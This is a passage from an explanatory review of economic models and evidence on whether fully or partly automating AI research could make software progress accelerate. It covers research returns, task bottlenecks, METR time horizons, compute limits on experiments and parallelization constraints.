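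In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers. They combined these counts with existing estimates of how fast efficiency had improved in three fields, and fitted the Jones equation to each field. Their central estimates are about 1.9 for language models and 1.3 for computer vision. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, their 90% range runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

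They also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and compute spending between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew at a continuous rate of about 85% a year and compute spending at 130%. They give compute two thirds of the weight, so research effort grew at about 115% a year, while efficiency grew at about 110%. This gives an r of 0.96, roughly half the value they found for language models when they measured effort by counting papers.

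*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the lowest published estimate of r, 0.83, for computer chess. The chess data are unusually good because ratings show how much programs improved over time, whereas the language and vision estimates rely on a single average growth rate. But improving a chess program may have little in common with improving a language model.

Besides vision and chess, Eth and Davidson cite values of r of 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. Efficiency typically improved by 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, which gives an r of around 4. They advise taking this estimate "with an especially large grain of salt".

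They then adjusted for gains that these studies miss. Further training and better tools for using a finished model might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might raise it by another factor of two. These adjustments gave a range of 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed number of chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from the evidence on computer vision, makes similar adjustments and settles on a median of 1.2 for r.

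| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running models, laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted by judgment | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language model papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
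| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, adjusted for fixed chips | None | 0.5–2 |

The ranges are not directly comparable because Ho and Whitfill give 90% ranges, those for Tadepalli and for chess are 95% ranges, and the other two depend heavily on judgment. The six estimates are also not independent evidence, since Eth and Davidson's and Davidson and Houlden's both draw on earlier work by the research group Epoch AI.

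Almost every range includes 1. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress would accelerate, at least initially, after full automation at about 60%, and Davidson and colleagues put it at about 50%. The evidence does not justify much more confidence than that in either direction.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure effort. Ideas spread between fields, so it is hard to say whose work produced an improvement. For example, most language models use "residual connections", which let information skip over parts of a network. This technique owes much to computer vision research, which a count of papers about language would leave out. Similarly, a count of OpenAI's staff leaves out the academic research that OpenAI uses.

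These omissions can change r considerably. Suppose efficiency and a laboratory's staff both double every year, so that r appears to be 1. If the improvements came from a wider community that doubles only every two years, r is actually 2. Ho and Whitfill think this bias probably makes estimates based on laboratories too low, because academic research has grown more slowly. But they note that academic ideas might be of little use at the scale of the largest models, in which case the laboratory's own staff would be the better measure.

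Efficiency is just as difficult to measure. Most estimates use the computing power needed to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on the computing power needed to run the model. Chan and colleagues cite research that found the price of running a model at a given level of ability fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware explains part of that fall, but the wide range shows how much an estimate of r could depend on the choice of task.

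Tadepalli's model also includes the spread of automation to new tasks. He tested which of its uncertain inputs matters most. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, compared with 24% for all the other inputs combined. AI companies could therefore reduce this uncertainty considerably by publishing how quickly the cost of running their models falls on a fixed set of research tasks.

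### A tenfold rise in about a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. Averaging over the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^0.39, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, when software is roughly 360 times as efficient.

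They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly better software doubles training efficiency. Rounding up to nine doublings, they get:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The calculation assumes that AI has fully automated research, that r stays constant, that AI labour grows in proportion to efficiency, and that neither compute nor data limits progress.

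The calculation may be too cautious because it assumes that the first doubling happens at today's pace, which implies that replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI researchers brings no immediate gain. Davidson and Houlden guess that full automation would immediately make software progress about eight times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024. If they are right, most of the tenfold increase would come at the start.

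A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated effort would make it less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately and hope the ratio is still reliable. But the ratio determines only whether progress accelerates. The rate of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β.

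With a lower λ and the same r, the tenfold increase takes longer. If λ is 1, β has to be about 0.72, and the increase takes about 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 0.7, it takes about 32 months. Software would also have to improve much more by then, about 4,000-fold with λ at 1 and 130,000-fold with λ at 0.7. The 17-month figure is therefore better read as an example of what strong returns could do than as a central forecast.

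### What the past cannot show about automated research

Economists developed the Jones equation for economies in which the number of researchers and the level of technology grow by a few percent a year. An automated workforce could grow far faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand it 100-fold within months or years, while the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. The equation might fail at such speeds. For example, it implies that an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, but they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

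Past progress also took place while the supply of chips was growing rapidly. Some improvements work well only in large models, so each increase in scale may have given researchers new easy ideas to find. Eth and Davidson warn that the difficulty of finding ideas could rise much faster once the number of chips stops growing. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Under one simple model, accounting for this need would cut all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r to a third of their original values, putting every one below 1.

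There is also little historical evidence about the value of AI researchers who are smarter than people rather than just more numerous. In the Jones equation, enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If intelligence counts for more than numbers, gains in ability could expand the effective workforce faster than the equation allows, and r would be higher. But Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has probably grown more slowly than efficiency. Measuring progress by intelligence could therefore give a lower r.

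Finally, r need not stay constant. Davidson and Houlden subtract a fixed amount from r each time efficiency doubles, so that r reaches zero when software is as good as it can be. They think this limit lies between a million-fold and a ten-million-billion-fold improvement beyond the first AI systems that can fully automate AI research. Suppose r starts at their median of 1.2 and the limit is a ten-billion-fold improvement away, or about 33 doublings. r then loses about 0.036 with each doubling and falls below 1 after five or six. Progress would begin to slow at that point, when software was roughly 50 times as efficient and almost all the possible improvement was still to come.

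## Partial automation: how the tasks left to people set the pace

Long before AI can do every task in AI research, it may do some of them almost instantly while people do the rest. Suppose a team spends five weeks writing the code for a project and another five choosing the experiments and interpreting the results. Even if AI writes the code instantly, the project still takes five weeks, so better coding systems alone can at most double the speed of research. To finish in one week, the team would also need AI to take over four of the remaining five weeks of work.

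Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. If AI does a share f of the work in negligible time, research becomes 1/(1−f) times as fast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) bases its forecast on this law and assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research in January 2026, which makes research 1.33 to 2 times as fast as without AI.

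### Weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), put the same idea into a model of the whole economy and then applied it to research. They split research into many tasks, some of which machines can do and some of which only people can. The tasks complement each other, so output depends mostly on the scarcest ones, the "weak links". Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix at great speed but still needs a person to decide which matrix to invert.

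Some historical evidence supports this view. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers do arithmetic about 100 billion times as fast as they did during the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. The economist William Baumol described the underlying pattern in 1967. Industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as agriculture, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly take up more of it. In AI research, the equivalent would be code that costs almost nothing and staff who spend nearly all their time on judgment.

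Automation still helps, because people can move to the tasks that remain. Suppose 100 researchers share 100 equally demanding tasks. Once AI can do 50 of them, each remaining task has two researchers instead of one. If automation stops there, research effort doubles only once. The long-run growth rate ends up no higher than before, since new ideas keep getting harder to find.

If AI instead takes over half of the remaining tasks every year, the number of researchers per task doubles every year, to two, four and then eight. Research effort can therefore keep growing exponentially with the same 100 people, even though AI never takes over every task. Productivity at each task also starts to grow faster once AI takes it over. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that in the United States, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage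 points a year faster than people's.

### How easily one task can make up for another

In practice, doing more of one task can often make up, at least a little, for a shortage of another, although Amdahl's law assumes it never can. For example, a team short of expert judgment might have AI program the same experiment three times independently and trust the result only if all three versions agree.

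Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is 0.5, a 10% fall in the cost of one task relative to another leads a laboratory to do about 5% more of it relative to the other. If σ is zero, the laboratory keeps the same proportions whatever the costs. As long as σ is below 1, people remain a bottleneck until AI can do every task. Aghion and colleagues show that when σ is exactly 1, growth could become infinitely fast even if people kept some of the tasks. Above 1, enough AI labour could make up for having no people.

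The easiest case to work through is σ = 0.5, where total research output is the harmonic mean of the output of each task. If there are two tasks, coding and interpretation, and each has an output of 1, research output is 2/(1/1 + 1/1) = 1. If AI then supplies unlimited code and all the people move to interpretation, doubling its output to 2, research output rises to 2/(0 + 1/2) = 4. One doubling comes from people moving, and the other from plentiful code partly making up for limited interpretation. With σ = 0, research output would equal the smaller of the two outputs, so it would only double.

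Tadepalli gives the formula for any σ below 1. If r is the output of each task, total research output is:

R = [average of r^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The inner exponent is negative, so a task with unlimited output adds nothing to the average. If α is the share of tasks that AI can do, the people spread themselves over the remaining 1−α, and each of those tasks gets 1/(1−α) times as much labour as before. Putting this into the formula gives the most research that a fixed group of people can produce with unlimited AI labour, as a multiple of what they would produce without AI:

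ceiling = (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

With σ = 0, this is Amdahl's law. The table also covers σ = 0.61, which Tadepalli uses, and a case in which AI supplies 100 times as much labour as people do, rather than an unlimited amount.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0, unlimited AI labour | σ = 0.61, unlimited AI labour | σ = 0.61, AI labour 100 times human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 | 68 |
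| 99% | 100 | 134,000 | 101 |

The very large figures in the third column require an equally large AI workforce. Research output cannot exceed the total supply of human and AI labour, so with 100 units of AI labour per unit of human labour, it can rise at most 101-fold. The figures are multiples of research output, and progress speeds up by less than that if researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, is 0.6, ten times the research output makes progress about four times as fast.

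Nobody has estimated σ for tasks within AI research. The 0.61 comes from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, which allows a range of 0.17 to 0.83. Other models of AI-driven growth use 0.5 or 0.67. All three central values draw on studies of how machines replace labour across whole economies, which may not apply well to a laboratory. Across *GATE*'s range, the ceiling at 50% automation runs from 2.3 to 59. *GATE* calls a single, constant value "quite simplified", since the relationship between human and AI labour will probably change over time. A short takeoff might keep σ low, because laboratories would have little time to reorganise their work around what AI does well.

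### When the speed-up comes

How early research speeds up during a takeoff depends largely on σ. If AI labour is unlimited, the ceiling formula gives the share of tasks that AI must be able to do before research output reaches a given multiple.

| Research output | Share needed if σ = 0 | Share needed if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 24% |
| 10 times | 90% | 59% |
| 100 times | 99% | 83% |

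With strict bottlenecks, most of the gain comes at the end. Going from 50% to 51% automation raises the ceiling from 2 to 2.04, while going from 98% to 99% raises it from 50 to 100. Jones concludes that weak links delay the large gains until people have automated the vast majority of them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses the same logic to argue that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks, so if full automation is possible, it is hard to construct a scenario without explosive growth at that point. These conclusions can both be true, in which case a forecaster who saw little acceleration at 80% automation would have learned little about what happens at 99%.

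To see the effect on takeoff length, suppose that automating each further 10% of tasks takes as much research as people would do in a year without AI. Going from 20% to 100% would then take eight years without AI's help. If AI labour is unlimited and progress is proportional to research output, it takes 3.2 years with strict bottlenecks (σ = 0) and 1.3 years with looser ones (σ = 0.61). AI can do half of the tasks after about two years in the first case and one year in the second, so about half of the difference arises before AI reaches the halfway mark.

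The example assumes that all progress in automation comes from research. If much of it came from adding chips, σ would matter less for the length of the takeoff, though it would still affect how much progress researchers made on other things in the meantime.

Bottlenecks also make it harder to date a takeoff's start. A laboratory that found AI had doubled its research output would infer that AI could do half of the tasks if σ = 0, but only about a quarter if σ = 0.61. In the second case, the laboratory would have barely passed the 20% that marks the start of Davidson's interval.

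### Why AI needs to do more tasks and do them more cheaply

The ceiling applies to a laboratory with unlimited AI labour. Tadepalli considers the case where the numbers of chips and human researchers are fixed, so only better software can increase the supply of AI labour. In his model, better software helps research by raising both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute.

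Greater efficiency cannot make up for tasks that AI is unable to do. If AI can still do only half of the tasks and σ is 0.61, research output cannot exceed about six times its original level, however cheap AI labour becomes.

Automating more tasks does not always increase research output. Suppose a company's chips can run just enough AI to match the work of its human staff. When AI can do half of the tasks, people do one half and AI does the other, and research output doubles. If AI then learns the remaining tasks without becoming more efficient, output stays the same, because every copy that starts on a new task has to leave an old one.

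Progress can therefore keep accelerating on its own only if efficiency and the capability ceiling both improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli measures the returns to research on each in doublings. The efficiency returns are the r of the previous section, applied to the cost of running AI. The capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both returns must exceed 1, and in the long run the smaller one determines how strongly progress accelerates.

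His central estimate of the efficiency returns is 1.07. For the capability returns, he estimates that better software alone shrinks the share of work that only people can do at a continuous rate of about 116% a year. Research effort grows at about 86%, so with σ at 0.61 the capability returns are:

1.16 / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient and cuts the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5. Because the tasks complement each other, that cut raises the ceiling about 11-fold. Efficiency barely meets its condition, and capability meets its own by a wide margin.

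Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from plausible ranges, which he chose to cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, only capability improved fast enough, and in 7%, only efficiency did. The 49% depends on the ranges he chose, and he warns that it "is not the probability" of an explosion. He thinks the historical data are too noisy to support a precise probability.

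The finding that efficiency is more likely to be the limit is more robust, since efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the draws. It also holds under quite pessimistic assumptions about bottlenecks. With his other central values unchanged, capability returns are still about 1.35 even if σ = 0. They fall below 1 if σ is zero and very long tasks also make up a much larger share of research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a similar result for the whole economy by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026). In their model, growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

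However, the model leaves out the computing power that researchers use in experiments, which may be the most important bottleneck. This could make its predicted progress too fast. The model also treats any improvement on a task AI can already do as extra efficiency, so an AI system with far better judgment than any person about which experiments to run would count only as a more efficient source of ordinary judgment. This could make the predicted progress too slow.

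### A length calculated from time horizons

Tadepalli's conditions cover only whether progress eventually accelerates, but his method for estimating capability can also give a rough estimate of how long a takeoff lasts. The method starts from AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR measures time horizons on a set of mostly software tasks and usually reports them for a 50% success rate.

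Tadepalli converts a horizon into an automated share by assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He weights each task by the hours it takes people. He also assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of task length cuts the share of work in still longer tasks by the same proportion. The tail index, k, determines that proportion, and a high k means that little of the work lies in very long tasks.

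His central estimate of k is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work still left to people. At 20% automation, people still do 80% of the work. Five doublings would reduce this to 32%, 13%, 5%, 2% and finally 0.9%. Reaching 99% automation therefore takes slightly fewer than five:

log₂(80 / 1) / 1.31 ≈ 4.8 doublings

METR found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. The table converts these rates into lengths. This calculation is an extrapolation from Tadepalli's inputs, and he does not make it himself.

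| Tail index k | Doublings from 20% to 99% | Length at 131 days each | Length at 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.87 | 3.4 | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |
| 1.31 | 4.8 | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 0.52 | 12.2 | 4.4 years | 6.5 years |

The calculation stops at 99% because, with a Pareto distribution, the automated share never reaches 100%. It does not estimate how long the last 1% would take.

### How far to trust the calculation

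The weakest input is the tail index. Tadepalli fitted it to only 15 tasks, which took people between four and 18.5 hours. When he lowered the minimum to one hour, the index fell from 1.31 to 0.52. The value of 1.87 comes from a study of open-source programmers, whom METR had asked to contribute jobs of two hours or less. Data on tasks from 44 occupations give 1.34, which is close to the central estimate, but few of those tasks resemble AI research.

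With k at 1.31, the formula gives 99% automation at a horizon of about 107 hours, or less than three working weeks. That would leave only 1% of the work in AI research in longer tasks, which is hard to believe when many projects last for months. Researchers can divide a long project into short tasks, but somebody has to decide how to divide it and whether the results fit together, and that is itself a long task. The true k is therefore probably lower than 1.31, and if the horizon keeps growing at the same rate, the interval is probably longer than 1.7 years.

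METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, with automatic scoring, a clear scope and little need for outside context. By the formula, a system with a 16-hour horizon could do 88% of AI research. If a laboratory had such a system and its staff still did most of the work, the formula would be overstating the automated share.

Requiring 80% success throughout, instead of 50%, would make the forecast dates later but leave the length unchanged, because METR found the same doubling time for horizons at both rates. The length does change if the standard rises during the takeoff. People might tolerate a 50% failure rate while they check everything, then demand much greater reliability once AI works alone. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that AI might have a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. If so, the horizon at 80% success is about a third of the horizon at 50%.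 At 131 days per doubling, raising the standard from 50% to 80% by the end of the interval would add seven months, and raising it to 99% would add 2.2 years.

Computing power matters more. Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to larger training runs, whose computing power grew about 4.5-fold a year. If that computing power stopped growing while software kept improving at the same rate, the 1.7 years would become 3.8.

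However, a constant doubling time leaves out the feedback loop. If AI doubled the average speed of software progress during the interval, and training compute kept growing as before, the interval would shrink from 1.7 years to 1.2. It would shrink by less than half because larger training runs would still supply much of the progress.

METR's forecast gives a much longer interval, about six and a half years. It starts with AI able to do 25–50% of AI research in January 2026 and reaches 99% in about 2032. The model includes feedback from AI to software progress, but it also has strict bottlenecks between tasks and some deliberately cautious assumptions. It uses effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, instead of time horizons. The automated share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows.

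Much of the disagreement is about how much automation a given improvement in AI produces. In the horizon calculation, ten times as much effective compute cuts the work left to people by a factor of about 8. In METR's model, once AI does nearly all the work, the same increase cuts it by a factor of only 1.7 to 4.6. METR describes its inputs as "basically educated guesses", so its longer interval is no better established than the shorter one, though the longer interval is easier to reconcile with the long, untidy tasks of real research. Laboratories could test the two views by recording every few months what share of a fixed list of research tasks new models can do.

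### How suddenly AI could take over

Forethought argues that AI is unlikely to take over research in a single jump, because every version of the feedback loop involves some delay and AI will probably learn the tasks one after another. Automation should be slower where tasks are more varied, where nobody has yet collected data on them, and where each attempt takes a long time.

By these criteria, AI should take over software research more suddenly than chip design or chip manufacturing. Software research tasks are less varied and are all done on computers. Much of the relevant data is already online, and the experts who could supply the rest work at the companies that train the models. Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note, and the ranking is more convincing than any estimate of how long each transition would take.

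In Forethought's transition, extra AI labour goes from adding a tenth as much as extra human labour to adding nine tenths as much. Bottlenecks can make this transition much shorter than the interval from 20% to 99% automation. Suppose σ is 0.61 and AI supplies 100 times as much labour as people do. When AI can do half of the tasks, extra AI labour still adds only about a twentieth as much as extra human labour, because labour is scarce in the tasks that people do. The transition would begin when AI could do about 60% of the tasks and end at about 85%.

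With k at 1.31 and a doubling every 131 days, this would take about five months, within an interval of 1.7 years. Research output would rise about fivefold over those five months. If AI labour also became more plentiful in the meantime, the transition would end later, because the remaining human tasks would stay scarce for longer.

Practical obstacles could make the change more sudden still. A laboratory may gain little from AI that can do 60% of a job if somebody has to explain the context, check the results and finish the rest. It might then leave the whole job to people until AI can do nearly all of it. For reasons like this, the *Takeoff speeds report* treats barriers to partial automation as evidence that the gap in training between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them might be very small.

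## Computing power for experiments and the limits of adding more researchers

Even a fully automated laboratory needs chips to test its ideas. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a week and its staff propose 300. If automated researchers raise the number of proposals to 300,000, the company can still run only 100. It can pick better ones, but once it picks about as well as anybody could, progress slows again because later ideas take more experiments to find.

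In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers discussed what might hold back autonomous AI research. Compute came up in 11 interviews and data in five. Some participants thought more scaling would solve the compute problem, while others saw compute as a potential barrier to explosive growth. Two participants also thought AI would find it easy to generate ideas but harder to tell good ones from bad. If they are right, adding a million AI researchers might mostly increase the number of ideas waiting for chips to test them.

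### Ten times the labour on the same chips

The benefit of extra labour depends on how well it can make up for a shortage of experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this as it did for research tasks, but now between labour and experiments. The same formula applies, with labour and experiments as equally important inputs that both start at 1. If σ is 0.5 and labour grows tenfold while experiments stay at 1, research output is 2/(1/10 + 1/1), or about 1.8. The table gives research output for other cases, also with experiments fixed at 1.

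| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A laboratory could also move chips from running AI researchers to running experiments. But if each use starts with half the chips, this can at most double the number of experiments.

Economists have mostly estimated σ for labour and machinery in other industries. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), these estimates imply that unlimited AI labour would make software progress between two and 100 times as fast. One estimate for US manufacturing puts σ at about 0.7, which implies that progress could become at most roughly six times as fast.

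Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automation could change it by several orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies have time to find new ways to use plentiful labour. AI might reorganise research in this way within days or weeks.

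Forethought's best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1, largely because it considers a maximum speed-up below ten implausible. This reasoning comes close to assuming the answer.

### What wages and chip prices show

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. Whitfill and Wu collected data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. They assume that people did all the research in those years.

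Their method relies on companies trying to do research as cheaply as possible. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using much more compute per researcher, while one that needs both in fixed proportions should keep the ratio the same. The equation is:

ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

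If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per person stays the same when σ is 0 and doubles when σ is 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means that compute per person would rise about sixfold. By this estimate, labour and compute replace each other easily.

They then replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training run. Chips had become cheaper, but the largest runs had grown so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

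The two results have opposite implications for a software explosion with a fixed number of chips. If σ is above 1, fully automated research speeds up whenever r is above 1, as in the Jones equation. If σ is below 1 and the number of useful experiments is fixed, research speeds up only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find "fairly implausible".

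They repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| Data or method | σ using research compute | σ using large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to predict company pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, unlike the first estimate. Pricing compute differently is therefore enough to put the first result in doubt.

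The data are also thin, with fewer than 30 observations, each for one company in one year. The figures for research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments therefore never changes in their data, although the second estimate is supposed to measure its effect. You's estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 implies that research compute was nine times training compute, not a third of it. Using the wrong ratio could distort both estimates if the true ratio changed, but would do no harm if it stayed constant.

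The first estimate uses better data, but adding training compute to its equation completely changed the result, which should not have happened if the equation were correct. The study is therefore better evidence about which assumption matters than about the value of σ.

### Whether experiments must grow with the largest runs

The number of experiments a laboratory can run depends partly on how large a test must be to be informative. Suppose a laboratory's largest training run uses a million units of computing power, and it has another million for research. If it can learn what it needs from tests a thousandth the size of the largest run, it can run 1,000 of them. Later, the largest run grows 100-fold and computing power for research grows tenfold. If tests of the old size are still informative, the laboratory can now run 10,000 of them. If tests have to grow in proportion to the largest run,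 it can run only 100.

Whether better algorithms relieve the shortage of experiments depends on the same question. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that algorithmic gains have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If experiments at a given level of capability remain useful, doubling software efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments. Progress would then speed up whenever r is above 1, whatever the value of σ. But Chan and colleagues note that the gains cancel out if experiments must keep pace with the largest training runs, because better algorithms improve both in the same proportion.

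AI researchers might also learn to extrapolate from smaller tests. If they could learn as much from a test a ten-thousandth the size of the largest run as from one a thousandth the size, they could run ten times as many tests with the same computing power. This ability would have to keep improving to sustain an acceleration, since Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed ability to extrapolate leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged.

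Researchers with better judgment could get more out of each experiment by designing it more carefully and stopping it early if it looked unpromising. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. Some improvements, such as better tools for using a finished model, need few large experiments, and a laboratory could shift its effort towards whichever approach compute limits least.

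Forethought also points out that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. It argues that if such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed. Forethought still puts the chance of a software explosion at only 10–40%, defining one as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year with no additional hardware.

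### Algorithms that work better at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason why progress might have continued as large experiments became scarcer. They set out to explain an earlier estimate, by Ho and colleagues, that language model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most individual changes less than doubled its efficiency. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer behind today's language models, brought only a 7.9-fold gain.

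They then trained both types of network at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. When they extrapolated to the computing power of 2023 models, the advantage reached 352-fold. Better rules for dividing computing power between model size and training data produced another gain that depended on scale, worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes accounted for 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

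Much of the apparent flow of new ideas may therefore have been a few ideas becoming more valuable as training runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency for small models might have improved only about 20-fold over the same 11 years. That is one doubling every two and a half years, compared with one every 11 months for models that grew with the historical trend.

If the number of chips stopped growing, existing ideas would no longer gain value in this way. A new idea as good as the transformer would still bring its full benefit at the scale already reached, but researchers might find it harder to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important improvement could look modest in small tests, or even make small models worse.

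The study also contains some evidence for small tests. Its largest transformer had only 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), yet the transformer's growing advantage was already visible. The effects of the changes made to transformers after 2017 barely depended on scale, so a laboratory could have judged those changes correctly with small models.

But trends found in small models don't always hold for larger ones. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used small models to work out how to divide computing power between model size and data. Their rule worked well at the sizes they tested but poorly for much larger models, where it mattered most, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022. Chan and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments. They can, but the correction shows that a published extrapolation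 can still be wrong.

The 352-fold figure extrapolates a trend very far, so small errors in the trend could change it substantially. The study also leaves out experiments on data, as well as everything since 2023, including much of the progress from reinforcement learning. It provides strong evidence that some improvements depend on scale, but not that most future improvements will.

### Research that cannot happen all at once

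More chips would not remove every limit on a large AI workforce. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds.

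The Jones equation doesn't limit how many researchers can usefully work in parallel, so Trammell adds "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. If a laboratory has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 100,000, the other 900,000 add nothing until the laboratory's methods improve.

Part of the limit comes from how long experiments take, because many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it cannot shorten each one indefinitely. The other part comes from coordination, since researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and spread themselves over different approaches.

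AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share complete records of their experiments. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to share its biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together, although developers could eventually train AI researchers to differ more in their thinking than people do.

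What happens after that depends on how quickly the methods improve. If they keep up with the growth of the AI workforce, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once, but the rate doesn't keep rising. So an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict an explosion, and almost no one has measured how quickly these methods improve.

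### How large the first jump could be

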